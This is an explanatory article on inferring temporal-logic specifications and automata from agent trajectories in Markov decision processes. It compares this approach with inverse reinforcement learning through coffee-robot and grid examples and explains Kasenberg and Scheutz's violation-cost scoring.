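# Mining Properties of Decision-Making Agents in Markov Decision Processes

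## What does it mean to infer a property of an agent from its behaviour?

Mining a property of a decision-making agent means inferring, from a record of its behaviour, a statement of the task it pursues or the rules it follows. The statement can be a formula in a temporal logic or a small automaton (a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads a sequence of events). Property mining is one of several problems that involve inferring what produced an observed behaviour. The best known is inverse reinforcement learning, which produces a reward function (numbers assigned to situations) rather than a statement.

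An observer sees a robot in an office building pick up a cup of coffee in the kitchen, carry it along the corridor into an office and put it down. The robot's aim may be to get coffee to the office, and it may also follow a rule against entering the office without coffee. Or it may only have to end up outside the kitchen, or it may have no aim and have wandered there by luck. All of these explanations fit what the observer saw, but they give different predictions of what the robot will do if the coffee machine is broken tomorrow.

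The example is only slightly simpler than a task used in research. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Ghiorzi, Colledanchise and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that tries to grasp a token and take it to a destination without letting its battery drain. They learned temporal properties of the robot in two simulations and in the real world.

### The robot's world as a Markov decision process

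The observer needs a model of the robot's surroundings to say anything exact, and the usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) uses a version with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a list of the actions available in each state, a start state, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The model also has a set of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts, and a labelling function $\mathcal{L}$ that maps each state to the set of propositions true in it. It leaves out the reward function that most definitions of an MDP include, because the paper's problem doesn't require one.

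The coffee robot can be in one of three places in a row (kitchen, corridor, office) and either holds coffee or does not, so there are six states. It can wait, move to a neighbouring place, pick up coffee in the kitchen if its hands are empty, and put coffee down in the office. Each time it moves with coffee, there is a 10 per cent risk that it spills it all. The example needs only two propositions, *coffee* (the robot is holding coffee) and *office* (the robot is in the office).

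A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the robot passes through. Its trace is what remains after the labelling function has replaced each state by its set of true propositions:

| Step | State | Next action | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | kitchen, empty hands | pick up | none |
| 1 | kitchen, coffee | move | *coffee* |
| 2 | corridor, coffee | move | *coffee* |
| 3 | office, coffee | put down | *coffee*, *office* |
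| 4 | office, empty hands | – | *office* |

The trace has already lost something. The kitchen and the corridor look the same in it, because no proposition separates them.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action, given the trajectory so far. The policy is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state. A robot that delivers one cup and then rests in the office does not have a stationary policy in this MDP. The state "office, empty hands" is the same whether the robot has delivered its cup or spilled it on the way, so it would need a memory to distinguish the two cases.

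The whole field also uses discounting, which multiplies any reward or cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later ones count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step 3 counts as 0.729, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ instead of infinity.

### Reward functions, and inferring them

A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. In reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of these numbers. An engineer might give the coffee robot a reward of 1 for putting coffee down in the office and 0 for everything else. Under the best policy for that reward, the robot goes straight to the office, since each step spent waiting reduces the discounted reward by a tenth. It then keeps fetching and delivering more coffee, because the reward doesn't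 depend on whether it has already made a delivery.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs this backwards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. In the usual set-up, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) states compactly, the observer knows the transition function but not the reward, has a set of expert trajectories, and seeks a reward $R^*$ under which the expert's policy is optimal. Often the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$; for the robot the features might be "a delivery happens" and "a step goes by in the corridor".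 The observer then looks for weights $w$ such that a policy optimizing them collects, in expectation, the same discounted total of each feature as the expert does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{w}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Ng and Russell's two motives for inferring an agent's reward function instead of copying its policy directly. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that succeed in a particular domain. The paper also quotes their remark that the reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior".

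### Temporal logic on a five-step trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, is a language for statements about traces. A formula consists of atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
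- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

A formula is true of a trace if it holds at step 0. For example, (¬*office*) U *coffee* means that the robot stays out of the office until it has coffee. At step 0 the robot has no coffee, so ¬*office* must hold there, and it does. At step 1 *coffee* holds, so the formula is true whatever happens afterwards.

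The formula G(*coffee* → X *coffee*) requires that a robot holding coffee still holds it one step later. Step 0 passes because the robot has no coffee yet. Steps 1 and 2 pass because the robot has coffee and still has it at the next step. The implication fails at step 3 because the robot has coffee then but not at step 4, and a single failure makes a G formula false.

The standard definition of LTL, which Kasenberg and Scheutz use, evaluates formulas on infinite traces, but observers only have finite ones. Five steps can be enough to refute "always" or confirm "eventually", but never to confirm "always" or refute "eventually". Neider and Roy's (2025) survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describes the common solution of adapting the definitions to finite traces. Under the adapted definitions, X φ is false at the last step, and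 G φ covers only the steps in the trace.

### Automata and the product MDP

A planner or an observer can use an automaton to track progress on a formula as the trace unfolds. The automaton has a finite set of states, a start state $q_0$ and a transition function $\delta(q,\sigma)$, which gives the next state when the automaton is in state $q$ and reads $\sigma$, the set of propositions true at the current step.

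The formula F(*coffee* ∧ *office*) means "at some point the robot is in the office with coffee". An automaton for it needs only two states, *waiting* and *done*. The automaton moves from *waiting* to *done* when it reads a set containing both propositions, and it never leaves *done*. On the trace above, it is in *waiting* after steps 0, 1 and 2 and in *done* after steps 3 and 4. A finite trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton finishes in an accepting state, which here is *done*.

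An infinite trace has no end, so acceptance depends on which automaton states recur forever. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs (Fin, Inf) of sets of its own states. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the run visits states in Fin only finitely often and states in Inf infinitely often. The delivery formula needs one pair, with Fin empty and Inf = {*done*}. For F G *office* ("from some point on, the robot stays in the office"), the automaton needs only two states, "inside" and "outside", which record whether the latest set contained *office*. Its one pair has "outside" in Fin and "inside" in Inf. Every LTL formula can be translated into such an automaton.

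The product MDP tracks the robot's state and the automaton's state together as a pair $(s,q)$. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to $s'$ with the same probability $P(s,a,s')$ as in the original MDP, and the automaton moves from $q$ to $\delta(q,\mathcal{L}(s'))$, where $\mathcal{L}(s')$ is the set of propositions true in $s'$. A transition that pairs $s'$ with any other automaton state has probability 0.

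Pairing the coffee robot's six states with the automaton's two gives twelve product states, one of which (in the office with coffee, still *waiting*) can never occur. The product adds memory to the state. "Office, empty hands, *waiting*" and "office, empty hands, *done*" are different states, so the robot that delivers once and then rests now has a stationary policy.

An end component of the product is a set of product states, with a set of allowed actions for each, such that an agent that takes only those actions never leaves the set and, if it gives every allowed action some probability, visits every state in the set infinitely often. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from Fin and at least one from Inf. For the delivery formula, the six *done* states together form an accepting end component. An agent that reaches an accepting end component can guarantee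 that it satisfies the formula, so maximising the probability of satisfying a formula reduces to maximising the probability of reaching such a component.

An observer cares about states from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula. Under (¬*office*) U *coffee*, a robot that enters the office without coffee has permanently violated the formula and can no longer reach an accepting component. Kasenberg and Scheutz need to find these product states to compute their violation cost, which measures how much of a trajectory one must ignore before the rest satisfies the formula.

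### The inference problem, and why fit is not enough

The input to the inference problem is a set of finite trajectories from an agent, called the demonstrator, or from several demonstrators with the same objective. Some methods also require the MDP, with its transition probabilities. The output is a specification, either an LTL formula or an automaton. Xu, Gavran and colleagues, for example, infer reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they read propositions. The specification should explain the behaviour and be short enough for a person to read.

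The list of atomic propositions is also an input, and it limits which properties a method can infer. If the list has no proposition for the kitchen, no method will return a rule about the kitchen.

A formula does not explain an agent's behaviour just because it is true of every trace the observer has seen. The formula "true" holds of every possible trace, and so does an automaton with a single accepting state that it never leaves. Asking for simplicity as well makes the problem worse because, as Neider and Roy point out, "true" is the smallest formula consistent with any set of positive examples (traces of the behaviour in question). IRL has the same problem, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

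A formula that allows only the traces seen also fails, because it fits them perfectly but predicts nothing. Many candidates lie between these two extremes, and positive examples alone give no reason to choose among them. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) explains the problem using a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold. Any finite sequence of examples from an infinite language could also have come from a finite language, so a learner needs information beyond the examples to justify preferring the general answer to the narrow one.

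Kasenberg and Scheutz compare the demonstrator with an agent that chooses uniformly at random among the available actions in the same MDP. On their account, a good formula is one that the demonstrator satisfies and the random agent does not. In the coffee world, a random robot that starts in the kitchen with empty hands satisfies (¬*office*) U *coffee* with probability 2/3, since it often picks up coffee before it enters the office. One trace that satisfies the rule is therefore weak evidence for it. Ten independent traces are stronger evidence, because a random robot would satisfy the rule in all ten less than 2 per cent of the time. A random robot always satisfies "true", so traces give no evidence for that formula, however many there are.

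This comparison needs some care about time. A random robot that wanders for ever will, with probability 1, sooner or later stand in the office with coffee, so over an infinite future F(*coffee* ∧ *office*) separates the demonstrator from chance no better than "true" does. Over a short stretch it separates them well: the observed robot got there in three actions, and a random one does so with probability 0.045. (Even a robot that is trying its best has only a probability of 0.81, because of the spills.)

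Negative examples are another source of outside information. If someone supplies traces labelled as wrong, the formula must be true of all the good traces and false of all the bad ones, which rules out "true" at once. Neider and Roy define the standard learning task as finding a smallest formula that does this. In their example, *q* occurs in the good trace and *r* follows two steps later, while in the bad trace *r* comes before *q*. The formula F(*q* ∧ F *r*) captures the order, which the learner would have had no reason to single out without the bad trace. Minimality still matters, because a long formula can always separate the traces by spelling out the first difference between each good trace and each bad one. But Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) observe in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that, for a medical device or a self-driving car, obtaining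 bad traces may involve injuring patients or pedestrians.

Their own remedy is to prefer specific formulas. They set a maximum size and look for a formula within that limit that holds for all the examples, choosing one only if no other such formula is strictly more demanding. The size limit rules out a formula that merely lists the traces, and the preference for demanding formulas rules out the trivial formula "true". Several formulas can qualify, since two formulas can each allow a trace that the other forbids.

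This remedy works without the MDP, which is useful when the system is a black box. But it does not capture the intuition that behaviour suggests intent when it would otherwise be surprising. The coffee robot, for example, always starts in the kitchen, so ¬*office* is true at step 0 of every trace. A search for demanding formulas is likely to keep that fact, although it concerns the building and not the robot's aim. A comparison with random behaviour rejects it, because robots acting randomly start in the kitchen too.

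### From software logs to agents

Mining rules from traces began in software engineering, where the agent was a program. Tools that check programs for errors need formal specifications, but programmers rarely write them. Ammons and colleagues proposed inferring them from programs as they run. Their example is the protocol for network sockets, in which a program creates a socket, prepares it, accepts connections, reads and writes, and closes it. Their tool learns a probabilistic automaton from traces of these calls, drops the rarely used transitions, and presents the rest as the specification. This assumes that common behaviour is usually correct. Their sample program has a bug, a rare branch on which it exits without closing the socket. A checker using the mined automaton could find this bug even if no recorded run took that branch.

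*General LTL Specification Mining* (Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, 2015) presents Texada, a later tool that produces LTL formulas. The user supplies a template such as G(*x* → X F *y*), which means "*x* is always followed by *y*". Texada substitutes the events in a log for the variables and keeps the formulas that hold on every trace. The paper's example log has four login sessions and four kinds of event, which gives twelve candidate formulas in which *x* and *y* differ. Only one holds in every session, and it states that a guest login is always followed by authorization. However, the log contains only two guest logins, and the formula holds in the other two sessions because there was no guest. To expose such cases, Texada can report support (the number of time points at which the rule could have failed and did not) and confidence (that number as a share of all the points at which it could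 have failed).

The template excludes the trivial rule "true", since a person has already decided which kind of rule is interesting, but it doesn't exclude rules that hold only by accident. In *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, Lemieux and Beschastnikh ran Texada on 87 traces of a program using a stack. It reported that a call to remove an item always came before the first call to add one, which was true of the log but is not something one would normally require of a stack. Lemieux and Beschastnikh concede that telling correct rules from incorrect ones may be difficult in general. The field has still grown large. *A Systematic Literature Review on Mining LTL Specifications* (Germiniani, Nicoletti and Pravadelli, 2025) reviewed 110 papers on hardware and software alone.

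Kasenberg and Scheutz applied this idea to agents in MDPs. They cite Texada among their predecessors and say their strongest influence was a 2015 paper by Chivilikhin, Ivanov and Shalyto, which used genetic programming to find temporal formulas for finite-state machines. The earlier miners dealt with deterministic program traces, but a robot in an MDP can do everything right and still spill the coffee by chance. If ten robots each make one direct attempt at a delivery, the probability that all ten succeed is about 12 per cent. A miner that keeps only formulas true of every trace would therefore most likely discard F(*coffee* ∧ *office*), which describes what the robots were trying to do. For this reason, Kasenberg and Scheutz score formulas by degree and distinguish what actually happened from what the demonstrator expected to happen.

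## Why infer a formula or an automaton instead of a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning judges a policy by its average result, so a few trips with spilled coffee do not rule out the right reward function. Chance alone is therefore no reason to prefer a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz give two reasons, both from a paper they wrote with Thomas Arnold. People may find an inferred reward function hard to understand and correct, and some goals depend on the order of events in ways that a reward function cannot represent. In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues added that a reward function whose values were chosen for one environment may not suit another.

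### Reading and correcting the answer

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) respond to a proposal by Stuart Russell and others to use IRL to teach machines what people want, including ethics. They worry, among other things, about demonstrators who behave badly. In their example, an agent in a shop can buy or steal a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. If the shop catches it stealing, it incurs a penalty of 100. Buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, so the best policy is to steal whenever *p* is below 0.3. An observer who infers a reward from this agent's behaviour will get one that favours shoplifting.

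Inferring a formula from the same data will also produce a bad rule, and Arnold and colleagues grant that the problem lies in learning morality by watching, not only in IRL. They object that a reward function is harder to repair. Suppose the inferred rule is F(*trinket* ∧ *outside* ∧ ¬*paid*). A person can see what is wrong with it and change ¬*paid* to *paid*. To repair a reward function, the same person has to find which numbers led to the theft and work out how changing them would affect the optimal policy. Arnold and colleagues add that people expect an agent in a social setting to explain its actions and accept correction while it is still acting. IRL provides no explicit rules for either purpose.

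Arnold and colleagues' claim that formulas are easier to read than reward functions is plausible when the formula is short and the reward is opaque, but weaker elsewhere. If a neural network computes the reward from camera images, a reader learns almost nothing from its weights. But a weighted sum of a few named features ("trinket: +60, caught: −100") is easier to read than most formulas with three nested operators. Here it is also more informative, because it shows that the agent steals when the expected penalty is too small. Arnold and colleagues offer no experiment in which people try to correct inferred formulas or reward functions.

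### Goals that depend on history

For the claim about history they have a proof. Their example has a middle state, in which the proposition *q* holds, and a state on either side of it. In the left state *p* holds, and in the right state *r* and *s* hold. The only move from either side is back to the middle, and from the middle the agent can go left or right. It has to obey two norms:

- After *p*, *q* must come next, and *r* straight after that.
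- After *s*, *q* must come next, and *r* must not come straight after that.

An agent that enters the middle from the left or the right must therefore continue in the same direction. The correct action there depends on which side the agent came from, which the state does not record.

For any reward on states, actions and next states, a standard theorem about MDPs guarantees that some stationary deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is optimal. Such a policy always leaves the middle in the same direction, so it breaks the norms. In the example from Arnold and colleagues, an agent that always goes right breaks the second norm on every visit to the middle except the first, so the failure rate is higher than the half they give. The correct behaviour can at best tie with behaviour that breaks the norms, as it does under a reward of zero everywhere.

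### How general is the problem?

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks have this defect. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current transition and not on anything earlier. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. They then consider three kinds of thing that Alice might mean by a task:

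- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must give all of these the same, highest value and every other policy a lower one. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.)
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice may regard some as excellent, some as tolerable and some as disastrous, and have no view about the rest.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal in under twenty.

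For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks for which no Markov reward works. For example, suppose a robot moves on a grid, its state is its position, and its task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable (always north, always south, always east or always west), and no Markov reward ranks those four above all the others.

A smaller example of theirs shows why. There are two states, left and right, with actions 1 and 2 in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. Suppose for simplicity that the actions have no effect on where the agent goes. Write $V(a,b)$ for the value of choosing $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, and $r(b)$ for the reward of action $b$ on the right. Each acceptable policy has to beat the unacceptable policy that agrees with it on the left:

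$$V(1,2) > V(1,1) \;\Rightarrow\; r(2) > r(1)$$
$$V(2,1) > V(2,2) \;\Rightarrow\; r(1) > r(2)$$

The two cannot both hold, because a Markov reward values the choice on the right regardless of the choice on the left. In this task, whether either choice is correct depends on the other.

To check how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the examples are not isolated cases, although a random set of policies is hardly a typical human goal. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that take an environment and a task and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

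The theorem covers only finite environments, deterministic policies and rewards that are Markov in the environment's existing state, and Abel and colleagues leave history-based rewards to future work. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also interprets the theorem as a limit on rewards that are Markov "with respect to the same state space". The result also changes if the reward is a list of numbers instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any given set of deterministic policies, there is a reward of this kind that characterises it.

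The theorem also does not show that temporal logic would do better. Temporal logic does better on the grid task, where the formula is G *north* ∨ G *east* ∨ G *south* ∨ G *west*, but only if the propositions include the direction of each move. Someone who added the direction to the propositions might equally have added it to the state.

### "Coffee, then office" in three versions

That last remark is the main reply to Arnold and colleagues, and a small example can test it. Suppose the office robot has a built-in flask that never spills, and a machine fills it whenever the robot enters the kitchen. The state now records only whether the robot is in the kitchen, corridor or office, which are in a row as before. The robot starts in the corridor, and its task is to get coffee and then go to the office.

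**A reward on the state.** With a reward of 1 for every step in the office, the robot goes straight there with an empty flask. If the designer adds a reward of 2 for every step in the kitchen, the robot goes to the kitchen and stays there. The robot must go from the corridor towards the kitchen the first time and towards the office the second time. Changing the numbers doesn't help, because for any reward on these states there is a best policy that takes the same action in the corridor every time.

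The formula F(*kitchen* ∧ F *office*) is true of a trace if the robot is in the kitchen at some point and in the office later. The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in *empty*, moves to *filled* when it reads *kitchen*, and then moves to *done* when it reads *office*.

**A reward on an augmented state.** Suppose the state pairs each place with an automaton state, as in the product MDP. That gives nine pairs, two of which can never occur (the kitchen with *empty* and the office with *filled*). The reward is 1 for the move that takes the automaton from *filled* to *done* and 0 for every other move. A stationary policy can now go to the kitchen from "corridor, *empty*" and to the office from "corridor, *filled*". This is the policy the designer wanted, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is the best one. A robot that follows it collects the reward on the third move, where it counts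 as $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A robot that visits the office first, and then has to go to the kitchen and back, needs five moves and gets $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

So a reward can express this task, and the same construction handles Arnold and colleagues' two norms if the state records which side the agent last came from. They anticipated this reply and call the technique "moral splitting", in which the agent stores just enough of its past to tell apart states that differ morally. They answer that some process outside IRL would have to decide what to store.

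This seems right, and it moves the disagreement from what a reward can express to where the memory comes from. Storing the whole history would avoid having to choose what to remember, but each history would then be a separate state, so the robot would never visit the same state twice or apply what it learned in one state to another. The robot in the corridor has 8,119 possible ten-step paths through three rooms, but only seven product states can occur. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) make the same point about inference in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. An observer who does not yet know the task has to compare many hypotheses, each of which may need a different memory, so encoding the whole history for all of them soon becomes intractable. A formula or an automaton defines what has to be remembered, so inferring one also identifies the information missing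 from the state.

### What happens when the surroundings change

According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, IRL offers a compact way to transfer a demonstrator's goals to environments the demonstrator never visited. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, doubt that rewards transfer goals well. A designer who uses rewards has to put every outcome on one scale, and they point out how hard it is to choose a penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A penalty that produces sensible behaviour in one building may produce silly behaviour in another where the distances or risks are different. They propose stating the task in a variant of LTL and letting the agent work out what the task requires in each environment.

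Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example of an inferred reward failing. A robot on a grid has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. They ran maximum entropy IRL, a standard version that assumes no more about the demonstrator than the data require, on demonstrations of this task. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximises the resulting reward avoids the lava and recharges. When they removed one recharging tile without changing the reward or the discount factor, the agent's best path led through the lava.

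An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that reaching a charger gives a reward of 10, touching lava gives a reward of −3, and the discount factor is again 0.69. The nearest charger is three steps away by a safe route, or two if the robot touches lava on its first step. Once that charger is removed, the next one is six steps away by a safe route, or three if the robot touches lava.

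| | Safe route | Route through lava |
|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | $10 \times 0.69^3 = 3.29$ | $10 \times 0.69^2 - 3 \times 0.69 = 2.69$ |
| After the removal | $10 \times 0.69^6 = 1.08$ | $10 \times 0.69^3 - 3 \times 0.69 = 1.22$ |

The task has not changed, but the longer detour increases the total penalty for delay relative to the penalty for lava. The reward function penalizes lava but does not forbid it. A path through lava violates the formula G ¬*lava* ∧ F *charger* in both grids.

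This example uses a single grid and a very low discount factor (at 0.69, a reward ten steps away has lost about 98 per cent of its value). With $\gamma = 0.99$, the safe route is better in both rows of the table. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a different discount factor would fix their example, but object that choosing one by hand for each new grid defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments, yet have no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments share states and actions.

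Combining tasks raises a similar difficulty. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' full example adds water and drying tiles to the grid, with the rule that a wet robot must dry off before it recharges. Formulas for the two tasks can be joined with ∧, and a trace satisfies the result only if it satisfies both. The obvious way to combine two reward functions is to add them, which makes the robot's behaviour depend on their relative scale and on the discount factor. The robot may then earn more total reward by breaking one rule to satisfy the other.

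A formula carries over to a new building only if its propositions keep their intended meaning there. If *lava* is true of any red floor tile, the robot will also avoid red carpet. A different problem arises if the only way to a charger leads through lava. Every policy then satisfies G ¬*lava* ∧ F *charger* with probability 0, so an agent that maximises this probability has no reason to prefer any policy, even one that stays out of the lava without recharging.

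### Degrees and trade-offs

Rewards handle that case easily because they come in amounts. Three deliveries can be better than two, and hot coffee can be worth a scuffed wall. A formula is either true or false of a trace, and the plain score based on it (0 for success, 1 for failure) doesn't distinguish near misses from disasters. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's example, G *p*, a trajectory on which *p* fails once gets the same score as one on which *p* never holds. Their violation cost is an attempt to measure how badly a trajectory violates the formula.

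In a published review of *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* for NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer doubted that yes-or-no specifications could represent an objective such as running forward as fast as possible. The paper acknowledges that they cannot represent every reward, but suggests that one can often recast such an objective as a yes-or-no task. In its example, a runner in a race has some chance of losing at every time step, so the policy most likely to satisfy "win the race" is to run as fast as possible. With a 5 per cent risk per step, a runner who finishes in ten steps wins with probability 0.60, and one who takes twenty steps wins with probability 0.36.

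The recasting works, but the reason to run fast comes from the environment. On an empty track with no risk of losing, a runner who strolls to the finish satisfies the formula as well as one who sprints. An observer therefore could not use "eventually finish" to explain why someone sprints there, but could explain it with a reward function that includes a penalty for each step.

Littman and colleagues' variant, geometric LTL, builds a similar risk into the logic. Each temporal operator has a time window with a fixed chance of closing at every step. "Eventually φ" is true only if φ happens before the window closes, so an agent maximizing the formula's probability has to hurry. If the window stays open with probability 0.9 at each step, the chance of reaching the office in time is the expected value of $0.9^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps the robot takes. This is also the expected discounted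 reward for arriving, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 counted on arrival.

They added the windows because ordinary LTL is hard to learn from finite experience. Suppose a robot runs forever and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scuffing a wall at each step. It satisfies G ¬*scuff* with probability 0. A robot with no chance of a scuff satisfies the formula with probability 1, but no finite amount of observation can rule out a very small risk. If the window closes with probability 0.01 per step, the two robots score about 0.91 and 1, and small errors in the estimated risk lead to small errors in the score. The windows add a parameter that someone has to choose, much like a discount factor.

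*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of stationary policies each can produce. It finds that LTL and reward machines, which combine an automaton's memory with numerical rewards, can each produce rankings that the other cannot. Roughly, this is because a single formula sorts trajectories into only two classes where nothing happens by chance, so it cannot rank three deliveries above two and two above one. A discounted reward machine gives less credit for a later success, while "eventually" in LTL treats all successes alike. Some of the formalisms can express everything below them in expressivity, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

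An observer therefore has to choose a language before seeing what the demonstrator's goal is, and each choice brings its own errors:

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Inferring a formula or an automaton |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Trajectories or a policy; usually the transition probabilities; often a list of numerical features | Trajectories; a list of atomic propositions; for some methods, the transition probabilities or examples of bad behaviour |
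| **Output** | A number for each state or transition | A statement that is true or false of a trace, or a reward machine |
| **Assumption about the demonstrator** | It roughly maximises expected discounted reward | It satisfies the specification, or at least does so more often than an agent acting at random |
| **Assumption about the task** | Only the current state and action matter, unless someone has added memory to the state | The listed propositions are enough to state it; with a plain formula, success is all or nothing |
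| **Typical failures** | Many rewards explain the same policy; the reward misses the order of events; a change in the layout makes a forbidden short cut worthwhile | The formula is trivial or true by accident; a needed proposition is missing; near misses count as failures; the search is slow |

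## How do Kasenberg and Scheutz score a formula against behaviour?

Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their method to give partial credit to behaviour that nearly satisfies a formula. It gives each candidate formula two scores, and lower is better for both. The first compares how well the observed behaviour fits the formula with how well random behaviour does, and the second is the formula's length.

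The simplest measure is a formula's length, which counts each proposition, connective and operator as one symbol. For example, (¬*office*) U *coffee* has length 4 and G(*coffee* → X *coffee*) has length 5. Length depends on a formula's wording rather than its meaning, so ¬F ¬*office* is twice as long as the equivalent G *office*.

The method keeps the two numbers separate and looks for formulas that are Pareto efficient, which means that no other candidate is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. A designer who knows how much better the fit must be to justify an extra symbol can combine the two into a single score, but the paper doesn't specify that trade-off.

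### Why true or false is too coarse

True-or-false scoring treats a near miss the same as any other failure. SlimChance, the smaller of the paper's two test domains, shows how much information this can lose. It has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can choose *try* or *notry* in either. Choosing *try* leads to the good state with probability 0.01 and otherwise to the bad state, while *notry* always leads to the bad state. The single proposition, *good*, is true only in the good state.

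The demonstrator in SlimChance pursues G *good* but cannot achieve it, because it starts in the bad state and has already failed at step 0. Even if it tries at every step, it will spend about 99 per cent of its time in the bad state. It satisfies G *good* with probability 0, as does an agent that never tries. A true-or-false cost is 1 for both, so the observer cannot use it to tell which of them is pursuing the goal.

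### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz use the violation cost instead, which they define by cutting steps out of a trajectory. Let $N$ be a set of time steps and $\tau \setminus N$ the trajectory $\tau$ with those steps cut out. Cutting out step $t$ costs $\gamma^t$, and the violation cost is the total for the cheapest set that works:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N:\;\tau\setminus N\,\models\,\phi}\;\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t$$

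A trajectory that already satisfies φ has cost 0, since nothing needs cutting.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, a planning paper from the same year by Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), gives a simple case. A robot vacuum cleaner has a duty to keep all rooms clean at all times, and it finds a puddle that would damage it if it vacuumed it up. The robot waits for three steps while the puddle evaporates. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting out those three steps costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. (That paper also multiplies the cost by a weight for the importance of each rule. The weight is 1 for cleaning and 200 for avoiding damage, so waiting is the better choice.)

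The number of steps to cut can differ from the number of failures. Suppose that after its five-step trace the coffee robot stays in the office forever with empty hands. G(*coffee* → X *coffee*) fails once, at step 3, where the robot puts its coffee down. But cutting step 3 only moves the failure to step 2, which now comes directly before a step without coffee. The observer has to cut all three steps on which the robot holds coffee, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the cost is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439.

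*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes violation cost as the discounted size of the smallest set of steps that one must omit. This is nearly right, but because of the discounting, the set with the lowest violation cost can be larger than the smallest set. With $\gamma = 0.9$, omitting step 0 has a violation cost of 1, while omitting steps 10 and 11 has a violation cost of only 0.66.

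In their planning paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether a wrong matters less because it happens later. They consider two alternatives to discounting. Counting only the violations up to a fixed horizon would be just as short-sighted, and averaging the penalty per step over an infinite future would give temporary violations no weight.

A bigger limitation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that cutting steps from a trajectory can remove an event but cannot add one. Under F(*coffee* ∧ *office*), a robot that delivers coffee at any time has a violation cost of 0. If it never delivers, no set of cuts produces a delivery, so the definition gives no finite cost. For a plain "eventually" formula, violation cost therefore only distinguishes true from false. It gives useful degrees for rules that an agent breaks at particular moments, such as "stay out of the office until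 you have coffee".

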